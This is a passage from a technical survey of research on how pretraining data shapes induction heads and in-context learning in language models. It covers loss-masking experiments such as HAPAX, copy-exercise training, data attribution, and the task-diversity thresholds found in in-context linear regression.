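The measures also diverge in the grid of 60 models, although they roughly agree on where the boundary lies. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, the prefix-matching score was very high, but the heads had only a moderate effect on the output, weaker than in some models with less repetition. Near the boundary, some models rarely ranked the correct token first even though their heads scored well on both attention and output.

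Accuracy also rises later in training than the attention pattern does. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate formula to the point where accuracy on repeated sequences starts to rise. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, it gives about 9,200 updates, more than three times as many as for the prefix-matching score. In the run with a batch size of 512, the average rank of the correct token improved abruptly even though accuracy never rose noticeably. The model had therefore begun to learn the task, but did not yet rank the correct token first often enough to noticeably raise accuracy.

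## Adding and removing repetition in language-model pretraining

Aoyama and colleagues' language models formed no induction heads when too little of their training text contained repeated bigrams. The heads therefore need repetition, but this result doesn't show what else a model loses without repetition. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in ICL generally, not just in literal copying, and that this is true of large models too. Researchers have since tested this claim by reducing or increasing the training signal for copying during pretraining and checking what the model can still do.

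The result depends on whether a task is extractive or abstractive. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. For example, if the prompt pairs "foil car purple" with "foil", the model has to answer "pen" for "pen cloud window". In an abstractive task, the model has to produce something that the prompt doesn't contain, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", so copying alone can't solve it.

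### Training without a reward for copying

Sahin and colleagues trained language models with a billion parameters on The Pile, using the same settings as the Pythia models. One model trained normally. For another, they used a method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. If x_j is the token at position j, the ignored positions are

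$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some earlier } i \,\}$$

In the text "the black cat saw the black dog", the second "black" doesn't count towards the loss, because "the black" has already occurred. The second "the" counts because "saw the" is new, and "dog" counts because "black dog" is new. The model still reads all seven words and can use them to predict later ones.

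Training covered 41.7 billion tokens, and the rule removed 31.7% of them from the loss. A stricter variant removed 52.5% by also treating similar tokens as matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it. Its similarity threshold was deliberately low, so it also removed many tokens that have little to do with copying.

Before settling on this method, Sahin and colleagues tried to suppress the heads directly, but the model still learned to copy because copying lowered the loss. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the pattern weakened, but the model copied by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3, a model with 160 million parameters formed about three times as many such heads as it normally would.

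### How much copying remained

To measure copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's, and the stricter variant's was 89% lower.

A control experiment showed that this wasn't simply because the model learned from fewer tokens. The researchers trained another model for 5,000 steps, ignoring as many positions per text as HAPAX did, but choosing them at random. It scored 93.5% on the copying test, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for HAPAX at the same step.

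The HAPAX model also had fewer induction heads. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, most of them in a sudden early rise. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it developed gradually. With two other random seeds, normal training produced 8 and 9 such heads, and HAPAX training produced 1 and 2.

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also makes copying wrong at the positions that still count toward the loss. At "dog" in the example, an induction head would predict "cat". If "cat" had followed "black" again, the position would not have counted. At every position that counts, the current token therefore has a new successor, so the model can lower its loss by avoiding whatever followed that token before.

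The measurements suggest that the model learned to do this. Its accuracy at continuing repeated passages of ordinary text fell during training. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the normal model. A head that suppresses copying has to attend to the same earlier token as one that copies, which may be one reason some prefix matching survived.

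Another reason may be that some heads tend towards this pattern from the start. Sahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in that model's later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as combining pieces of a word, so later heads can receive their output even when training doesn't reward copying.

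### Abstractive tasks without the phase change

Sahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 abstractive tasks with five worked examples each. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance and the model can copy it. The researchers therefore reran every task using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

| Type of task (number) | Example | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
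|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for letters (8) | capitalise a word | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | present to past tense | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | country to capital | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | French to English | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | positive or negative review | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
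| All (34) | | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the standard version, HAPAX was better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the two models differed significantly. With the answer excluded, it was better on 26 of 28 such tasks. Both models learned to do abstractive tasks at about the same point in training, so weakening the induction heads did not delay this kind of ICL.

The figure of 26 out of 28 probably overstates HAPAX's advantage. When a review can only be positive or negative, excluding the correct answer from the examples means that all five have the opposite label. A model that follows the examples then fails, while a model that avoids repeating earlier words may answer correctly only because it avoids the label it has already seen. On this task, the normal model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, and HAPAX rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

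Translation and the tasks on word forms and meanings give cleaner evidence because their answers almost never recur, and excluding the few that do hardly changes the scores. HAPAX did significantly better than the normal model on eight of these twelve tasks and significantly worse on none. For example, it correctly put 78.2% of verbs into the past tense, compared with 55.3% for the normal model.

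The stricter variant did worse, averaging 10.9% in the standard version, about half the normal model's average. It beat the normal model on only 7 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, but on 16 of 26 with the answer excluded. It was nearly as good as the normal model at naming capitals (29.1% against 29.6%) and better at translation, even though it could barely copy. Since this variant ignored more than half of the training tokens, its weaker results on other tasks don't show that those tasks need induction heads.

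Sahin and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 2.8-billion-parameter models. In the standard version, HAPAX averaged 25.2%, against 23.0% with normal training. With the answer excluded, HAPAX did better on all 29 tasks where the difference was significant.

### The claim about induction heads and ICL

In the HAPAX experiments, abstractive ICL emerged on schedule without the sudden rise in induction heads, so that rise is not a precondition for all ICL. Yin and Steinhardt had found that disabling induction heads in finished models above a billion parameters does little harm to few-shot accuracy. Their finding left open the possibility that the heads were necessary earlier in training, before other mechanisms took over, but the HAPAX results count against it.

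HAPAX kept one strong induction head, several weaker ones, and about a third of the normal model's copying accuracy, so its results don't show that abstractive ICL needs no induction heads. Previous-token heads also formed in HAPAX, though the model depended on them less. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models' accuracy declined more gradually as the researchers disabled more of them.

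The results support the link between induction heads and extractive tasks. Among the extractive tasks where HAPAX and normal training differed significantly, HAPAX did worse on all but one. When the task was to repeat the first of three words, accuracy was 94.9% with normal training and 19.1% with HAPAX. Copying also matters for ordinary few-shot classification, where the correct label usually appears among the examples. HAPAX did much worse there, although part of the loss may come from its learned tendency to avoid repetition.

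The phase change that Olsson and colleagues observed also appears to be mostly a change in copying. In the normal model, the token-loss difference rose suddenly, while in the HAPAX model it worsened over training. Sahin and colleagues recalculated the difference using only texts in which an induction head could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden rise in the normal model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

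Other heads may explain how a model can learn abstractive tasks without much copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ordinary induction heads, which copy single tokens, from concept-level induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. Models use the concept-level heads to translate words and the ordinary ones to copy nonsense. When the researchers disabled the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Sahin and colleagues found that concept-level heads developed about as well with HAPAX as without it. Function-vector heads also formed, and disabling them hurt abstractive tasks more than disabling the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores.

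### Parallel structures in ordinary text

If abstractive ICL doesn't come from exact repetition, models must learn it from something else in the training text. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, had earlier proposed that they learn it from phrases that follow the same template. Ordinary text often contains such phrases, though it seldom contains lists of questions and answers. One of their examples mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases end with a year, so the earlier one works somewhat like a worked example for the later one.

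To find such pairs automatically, they used a language model. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the last token of the later phrase (P_before), trained the model for one step on the earlier phrase, and recorded the probability again (P_after). The strength of the pair is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{strength} = \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

If training on one phrase improves prediction of the other, the two probably follow the same pattern. For speed, the researchers trained on earlier phrases in batches instead of one at a time. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

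They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and trained GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text. They tested the models on nine tasks, including changing a verb's tense and copying the last token of the input. Removing parallel structures reduced ICL accuracy by 51% relative to training on intact text, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by 2%. The drop persisted when they left out parallel structures that were just repeated phrases.

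This fits the HAPAX results, because HAPAX leaves repeated pairs of tokens out of the loss but keeps most looser parallels. In the mortality example, "2013" still counts toward the loss because the pair "in 2013" is new. However, Chen and colleagues started from pretrained GPT-2 models that could already learn in context, and the random tokens trained those models not to continue patterns. The experiment therefore shows that breaking parallel structures can destroy ICL, but it is weaker evidence that those structures created it.

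### Adding copy exercises at equal compute

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) describes the opposite experiment, in which a model gets extra training on copying from short sequences mixed into The Pile. In one version, each sequence consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixes both kinds. At the start of training, one of these sequences came before half of the natural texts on average, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

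Sabry and Belz trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, and compared them with models trained only on natural text. Models of the same size had the same number of updates and the same sequence length, so the exercises replaced some natural text, as they would in practice if compute were limited.

At the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text instead had the higher early peaks, and 12 of its selected heads had a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the best model trained with exercises. Exercises in reversed copying produced almost no heads for reversed copying at any size, and the highest score was about 0.04.

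Models with higher induction scores were not better at ICL. On 14 standard few-shot benchmarks, average scores were nearly the same with and without exercises. The best exercise variant scored 22.5 against 22.7 without exercises at the smallest size, 23.9 against 23.6 at the middle size, and 24.3 against 24.2 at the largest. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, exercises made little difference in the smaller models. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text was clearly better.

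The exercises also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. They increased perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, from 21.8 to about 26 for the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 for the largest.

Sabry and Belz then disabled the strongest induction heads in each layer and compared the effect on the simpler tasks with that of disabling the same number of random heads:

| Parameters | Natural text only: induction heads | Natural text only: random heads | Copy exercises: induction heads | Copy exercises: random heads |
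|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text lost the most, so Sabry and Belz conclude that these models depend more on a few induction heads. They think the exercises may have produced extra heads that can substitute for one another.

The table supports this explanation only weakly, though the evidence that the copy exercises failed to improve ICL is stronger. In the smallest model, disabling random heads improved the score by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. In the middle model, the gap between the effects of disabling induction heads and disabling random ones is larger with copy exercises (14.1 percentage points) than without them (10.4).

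A simpler explanation is that the models didn't need the added repetition. Aoyama and colleagues found that stretches of The Pile as long as Sabry and Belz's contexts already contain much more reliable repetition than induction heads seem to require. Random tokens also have no meaning or grammar, so they can't teach a model the looser patterns that Chen and colleagues studied. Sabry and Belz leave open whether richer added sequences, longer contexts or larger models would give a different result.

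### Finding the texts that promote induction heads

Adding random copies treats all repetition as equally useful. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead describes a way to find the training samples that matter most to a particular head. Let θ_h be the head's weights, L(z) the loss on training sample z, and f a measure of how well the head does induction. The influence of z on the head is

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

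The first gradient gives the direction in which the loss on z changes fastest, and the last gradient gives the direction in which the head's induction behaviour changes fastest. H describes the curvature of the loss, and the researchers approximate it because calculating it exactly takes too much computation. If I(z) is positive, giving z more weight should strengthen the head. This prediction is based on a single point in training, so it needs testing.

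The researchers scored the influence of the samples that four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, saw while their induction heads were forming. The top 10% of samples contributed up to half of the total influence. The highest-ranked samples were full of repetition, such as XML tags, LaTeX formulas, program code and database entries. Some were meaningless, like a long run of the letters "Aczg". Samples that ranked highly for one induction head often ranked highly for others too, but much less often for heads of a different kind.

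They then retrained the models with the same seeds and data order, but ignored the top samples (at most 10% of the total) during this stretch of training. Induction heads formed later or more weakly. Inserting extra copies of those samples instead made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. Whether the top samples were removed or duplicated, the heads eventually reached similar scores, so the most repetitive texts affect how fast induction heads form but aren't necessary. The rest of the corpus still contains plenty of repetition.

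Artificial text based on the same patterns also worked. The researchers had a language model describe the structure of the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in all four models. Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than its own patterns did (9.8% against 2.6%).

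The artificial text worked better than the natural samples with up to 50,000 added samples but worse with 100,000, possibly because it was less varied. Unlike Sabry and Belz, the researchers found no clear harm to general language modelling, but they used smaller models than Sabry and Belz did and added the text only during a short period.

They also report that ICL rose and fell together with the induction heads, and take this as causal evidence that the heads support ICL. But they measured ICL as the difference in loss between token 500 and the first 50 tokens, which the HAPAX experiments suggest mainly reflects copying. A model may also learn things other than induction heads from repetitive samples. The result is good evidence that repetitive text promotes copying, but it is little evidence about abstractive tasks.

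Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the weight of individual tokens throughout training in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They estimated how sensitive each head was to extra weight on each token, and looked for the main patterns in these sensitivities. One pattern had tokens that complete a repeated bigram at one end and word endings at the other. They multiplied the loss on tokens at the repetition end by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each multiplier.

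With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and had higher prefix-matching scores. Normal models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads showed a similar trend. Removing the signal from repeated tokens throughout training therefore had a much larger effect than deleting the most influential tenth of samples for a short time, which agrees with the HAPAX results.

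### When repetition helps during training

The effect of extra weight also depends on when it comes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured how strongly training on one token affects the loss on another at different stages. They slightly varied the weights around a saved checkpoint and recorded whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together:

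$$\text{influence}(i, j) = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \ell_j(w)\big)$$

Here ℓ_i(w) is the loss on token i with weights w. The influence is negative when the two losses have positive covariance, which means that changes to w that improve one prediction tend to improve the other.

In Pythia with 14 million parameters, tokens that complete a repeated bigram began to help each other after about 128 training steps. The effect grew until about step 30,000 and then weakened. The researchers also trained a model of this size, saved checkpoints more often, and tested it on pairs of random sequences with no tokens in common, each repeated once. The influence between the repeated halves strengthened abruptly just after the induction scores began to rise. Since the sequences shared no tokens, the model must have been learning something general about repetition.

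To test whether timing matters, Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on these tokens by 4 for just 500 steps. They repeated this with different starting points, keeping the initial weights and the order of the data the same:

| Extra weight applied | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| early, before about step 2,000 | delayed, or no stable heads |
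| steps 2,000 to 2,500 | similar timing to normal, but high scores lasted longer |
| steps 4,000 to 4,500 and 5,000 to 5,500 | rapid rise during the extra weight |

The heads formed at around step 7,000 without extra weight on repeated tokens, and as early as step 5,000 with it. The influence measurements from the normal run predicted this pattern. Early on, improvements on different repeated tokens interfered with each other, so extra weight on those tokens didn't push the model towards a common solution. By step 4,000, the improvements increasingly reinforced each other.

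This seems to conflict with Wang and Murfet's finding that extra weight from the start of training makes induction heads form sooner. But they kept the extra weight throughout training, including the period when it helps, so the later benefit may have outweighed any early harm. The timing experiment also tested each window with only one run of a very small model. If the effect holds in larger models, it would be a reason to add repetitive text when induction heads begin to form, rather than mostly at the start, as Sabry and Belz did.

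### Choosing between stored facts and the prompt

When a prompt contradicts a fact that a language model has memorised, the model's answer can follow either the prompt or its parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights. This is a version of the contrast between IWL and ICL. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied how training data affects which source the model uses. Earlier research had found that models tend to rely on parametric knowledge for facts they predict with high confidence and on the prompt for less familiar ones, although no training objective explicitly requires them to use both.

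Kim and colleagues connect this behaviour to a mix of repetition, inconsistency and skew in the training data. Experiments on smaller networks suggest that repetition within a text encourages a network to use the context, and that a moderate skew let Chan and colleagues' networks use both the context and the knowledge stored in their weights.

Inconsistency in training text can help or hinder induction heads. When a text sometimes departs from what the model has memorised, memory alone leaves some errors, and in Musat and colleagues' analysis these errors keep an induction head learning. But copying from a text becomes less reliable if the text contradicts itself, and Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads don't form when repetition is too unreliable. A moderate amount of inconsistency could therefore keep both memory and copying useful, whereas too much within a single text would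 favour memory.

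## How many tasks the training data must contain

A network can memorise whole tasks as well as single facts and labels. For example, if its training texts use only ten ciphers, it can store the ten keys and use the context only to recognise which one applies. To find out how many tasks are enough to prevent this, researchers mostly use in-context linear regression, because the best possible predictor has an exact formula both for memorising the training tasks and for working out new ones from the context.

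### In-context linear regression and its two predictors

Each sequence contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. Every x is a vector of D random numbers, and y = **w**·x plus random noise with variance σ². The weight vector **w** is the task, and it stays the same within a sequence. The network has to predict each y from the current x and the earlier pairs. Before training, the experimenters draw a pool of M weight vectors from a normal distribution. Each training sequence uses one vector from this pool.

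Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared trained transformers with two ideal predictors. Both estimate the weight vector from the context and multiply the estimate by the current x. The memorising predictor knows the M vectors in the pool and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

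$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf w_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf w_i\cdot x_j)^2\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf w_l\cdot x_j)^2\right)}$$

The generalising predictor is ridge regression. It assumes that **w** could be any vector from the normal distribution:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{gen}} = (\mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf X + \sigma^2 \mathbf I)^{-1}\,\mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf y$$

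The rows of **X** are the inputs seen so far, **y** lists their targets, and **I** is the identity matrix. The term σ²**I** pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

Both predictors use the context, but the memorising one uses it only to identify a stored vector. For any finite pool of training tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on those tasks, which is the loss that training minimises. Ridge regression has the lowest possible average loss on new tasks drawn from the normal distribution.

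Suppose that D = 1, σ² = 0.25 and the pool contains only the weights 1 and −1. The formulas then simplify to

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \tanh\left(\frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \hat w_{\text{gen}} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If every example has x = 1 and the noise happens to be zero, they give these estimates:

| True weight | Number of examples | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
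|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the pool) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in the pool) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 (new) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The memorising predictor is almost exact after one example of the task from the pool. On the new task, more examples only move it closer to the nearest stored weight vector, which is the wrong answer. As the pool size M grows, the gaps between stored vectors shrink, so the two predictors become more alike.

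### The task diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues' main network had eight layers and received up to 16 eight-dimensional examples, with σ² = 0.25. It trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. They varied M up to 2²⁰, about a million.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network performed like the memorising predictor, very well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, which the memorising predictor does only at much larger M. It therefore did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but its loss on the training tasks was higher than it could have been.

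This change was gradual when the amount of training stayed the same. To look for a sharper boundary, the researchers increased the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024, so that the network saw more sequences from each task. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), this made the network less like ridge regression. One would expect that result whatever the number of tasks, because seeing more of each task should encourage memorising. Above the threshold, however, larger batches made the network more like ridge regression, even though the pool contained no new tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. A smaller network with four layers had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

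More data can therefore make a network worse at new tasks if the number of tasks is too low. Networks near the threshold still saw each task many times. With 16,384 tasks, the main network saw each one about 7,800 times, with new examples each time.

The researchers also tested tasks halfway between two training vectors. With 32 training tasks, the network did no better on these than the memorising predictor. With 1,024, it outperformed the memorising predictor but did worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

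### Learning curves on either side

Raventós and colleagues tracked the smaller network's predictions during training. When the number of tasks was below the threshold, the predictions first approached those of ridge regression, then moved away towards those of the memorising predictor. For pools of up to about 1,000 tasks, the number of training steps before they came closest to ridge regression grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled the number of steps.

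Above the threshold, the networks' predictions kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, with curves much like those of a network that received a new task in every sequence. Training four times as long, for two million steps, did not move the threshold. The networks above it still had not turned away from ridge regression, although by the M^0.47 rule they should have.

Another test averaged the weights of two networks, one trained on a finite pool of tasks and the other on unlimited tasks. With pools of about 8,000 tasks or more, the averaged network's loss on the pool's tasks was nearly as low as that of the two originals. With smaller pools, its loss was much higher. This suggests that networks trained on large pools reach essentially the same solution as networks trained on unlimited tasks.

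*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) also found that networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first generalise and then partly lose that ability. Networks trained on up to 64 tasks matched the memorising predictor, and those trained on 4,096 or more matched ridge regression.

### In what sense the network is non-Bayesian

A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, a set of assumptions about which tasks are likely, and updates it using the examples. An influential theory holds that ICL works this way, with the training tasks as the prior. If so, every network fully trained on regression would be a memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues call their networks non-Bayesian because those above the threshold do not behave like memorising predictors.

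The word can mislead because ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a normal prior. Networks trained on more tasks than the threshold behave as if they had this broader prior instead of the one that matches their training data. The researchers repeated the experiment with weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and above it the networks approached the performance of one trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. A network can therefore learn the distribution its training tasks were drawn from, not just a preference for normally distributed weights.

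A simpler explanation would be that the network memorises the pool imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored vector in the memorising predictor with a small cloud of possible vectors, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. When the pool held 8,192 or more tasks, the transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor. Simple blurring therefore doesn't explain the result, though a more complicated form of imprecise memory might.

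It is harder to rule out that the networks would become memorising predictors with much longer training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on the same kind of task, also in eight dimensions. It ended near the memorising predictor with up to 128 tasks, between that and ridge regression with 182 or 256, and near ridge regression with 362 or more.

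Carroll and colleagues explain the early preference for ridge regression by a trade-off between fit and complexity, which comes from Bayesian inference over a network's weights instead of over tasks. If this is right, a network trained on any finite pool of tasks should eventually stop using ridge regression, but networks trained on pools above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a difference between Bayesian inference and ordinary training, but reach no firm conclusion. "Non-Bayesian" therefore accurately describes the networks that researchers have trained, but not necessarily those that unlimited training would produce.

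### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues also varied the regression problem and the network:

| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| 8, 16 or 32 dimensions | about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks |
| stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | lower |
| greater width or depth, starting from the small network | higher |
| greater width, starting from the main network | no clear change |

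Weight decay lowered the threshold, but networks trained on more tasks than the threshold then matched ridge regression less closely. Greater capacity raised the threshold only in small networks, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that the main network was already large enough that extra capacity made no difference.

The threshold only doubled when the dimension D doubled, even though the number of vectors needed to fill the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with D. With 2²⁰ tasks, the networks stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, whereas the memorising predictor moved further from ridge regression as D increased.

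Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) help explain this in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. They analysed a single layer of linear attention (attention without the exponential) as the dimension d, the context length and the number of tasks k grow in proportion. When contexts are long and training sequences plentiful, the gap between the layer's error on new tasks and its error on training tasks is proportional to 1 − k/d if k is less than d, and zero if k is greater. The layer needs about d tasks because it has to learn how task vectors vary in each of d directions, rather than the position of every possible vector. The memorising predictor needs a number of tasks exponential in d to do well on new ones.

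This explains the threshold's linear growth but not its size, which was about 2,000 tasks per dimension instead of one in Raventós and colleagues' transformers. The theory's single layer also cannot reproduce the exponential weights of the memorising predictor, so the solutions available to it differ from those available to a full transformer.

In the model from *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily for any number of tasks, but the loss on new tasks rises during training if there are few tasks and falls if there are many. The model also needs more tasks in higher dimensions. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, which uses fixed features, with one that learns its own features. Training on more tasks made both learners better on new tasks, but it made the kernel learner less accurate on its training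 tasks, while the feature learner mostly improved without this loss.

### A race between memorising and generalising

In Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, the number of item-label pairs in the training set, K, plays a role similar to M. The outcome depended on whether the attention head learned to copy labels before the MLP had memorised them. A threshold therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pool has become too large to memorise.

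Nguyen and Reddy measure the head's progress on a clock that slows down as the MLP memorises:

$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'$$

As before, c₁ is the MLP's average probability for the wrong label. It starts at about 1/2, so the clock at first runs at the same speed as training. The head acquires ICL when the clock reaches

$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-\beta_0}$$

where N is the number of pairs in the context and β₀ the initial strength of matching. This time doesn't depend on K. If the MLP memorises everything first, the clock stops at a final value I_K(∞) below t_ICL, and ICL never appears.

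To find out how the final value depends on K, Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs alone on between 500 and 50,000 pairs. It grew like K^0.7, so ten times as many pairs give the head about five times as long. The threshold K* is the number of pairs at which the final value equals t_ICL. Since t_ICL is proportional to N, this gives

$$K^{*} \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

Doubling the context length doubles the time the head needs, so it should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. The exponent measured in the transformers was 1.41. This strongly supports the theory, because the predicted exponent came from MLPs that were given no context.

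As predicted, the median time to acquire ICL also grew in proportion to N, including in a two-layer transformer. The threshold also rose greatly, as predicted, when every context had equal numbers of both labels, which removes the helpful bias described earlier.

The clock's final value was finite even for 50,000 pairs, about five times the threshold for contexts of 100 pairs. So the MLP could have memorised far more than it did, which is evidence against limited capacity as the cause in this network. But if the pairs' frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, rare pairs keep the clock running indefinitely.

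The race fits two of the regression results: networks reach ridge regression before they memorise, and making the main network wider did not move the threshold. But it doesn't fully explain why networks above the threshold stay near ridge regression, because memorising could still clearly reduce their loss, whereas a network that copies labels has almost no loss left to remove. Capacity may matter too, as it seemed to in Raventós and colleagues' small network.

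Similar changes occur beyond regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a shift from the memorising to the generalising predictor across several tasks, including guessing the contents of urns. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, developed a theory of the competition between these predictors on artificial documents, each with one of a limited number of topics. The crossover it predicted closely matched the one in trained transformers, although they had not fitted any of its parameters to those networks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds on Markov chains instead of one.

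### Coverage instead of count

In all these regression experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training pool, so they were not unusual. M also does not measure how much the tasks differ from each other, and a network may learn less from a thousand nearly identical tasks than from a hundred very different ones.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore measured diversity by how much of the task space the training data covered. Each task was a weight vector of length 1, so it was a point on a sphere. For every training sequence, they drew a new vector from a cap on the sphere, made up of all points within an angle φ of a fixed direction. At φ = 180°, the cap is the whole sphere. They then tested the networks on tasks at every distance from the cap's centre.

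With caps below about 120°, the ten-layer transformers did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the cap's centre. With noise in the targets, the threshold was about 135°. The narrow-cap networks, however, did better than ordinary least squares when given only a few examples of a task from inside their cap. Ordinary least squares is a standard regression method that makes no assumption about which tasks are likely.

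Here too, the networks departed from the Bayesian predictor for their training data. A Bayesian predictor that knows the cap can do little better on a task outside it than choose the closest vector inside it. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more already generalised somewhat beyond this.

The 120° threshold did not change with the number of dimensions or with depth (two, three or ten layers), whereas the threshold in the number of tasks rises with dimension. But a 120° cap covers a larger share of the tasks in higher dimensions, from 75% of the sphere in three dimensions to about 94% in ten. The training data in the ten-dimensional experiments therefore left out only a small part of the task space, though that part contained the tasks least like the rest.

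Goddard and colleagues then varied the cap's angle and the number of tasks together, training 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks. Networks trained on few tasks from a wide cap did poorly even on new tasks inside it. Those trained on many tasks generalised only within the cap if it was narrow, and everywhere if it was wide. The boundaries between these outcomes were diagonal, so neither the angle nor the number of tasks alone was enough to predict the outcome.

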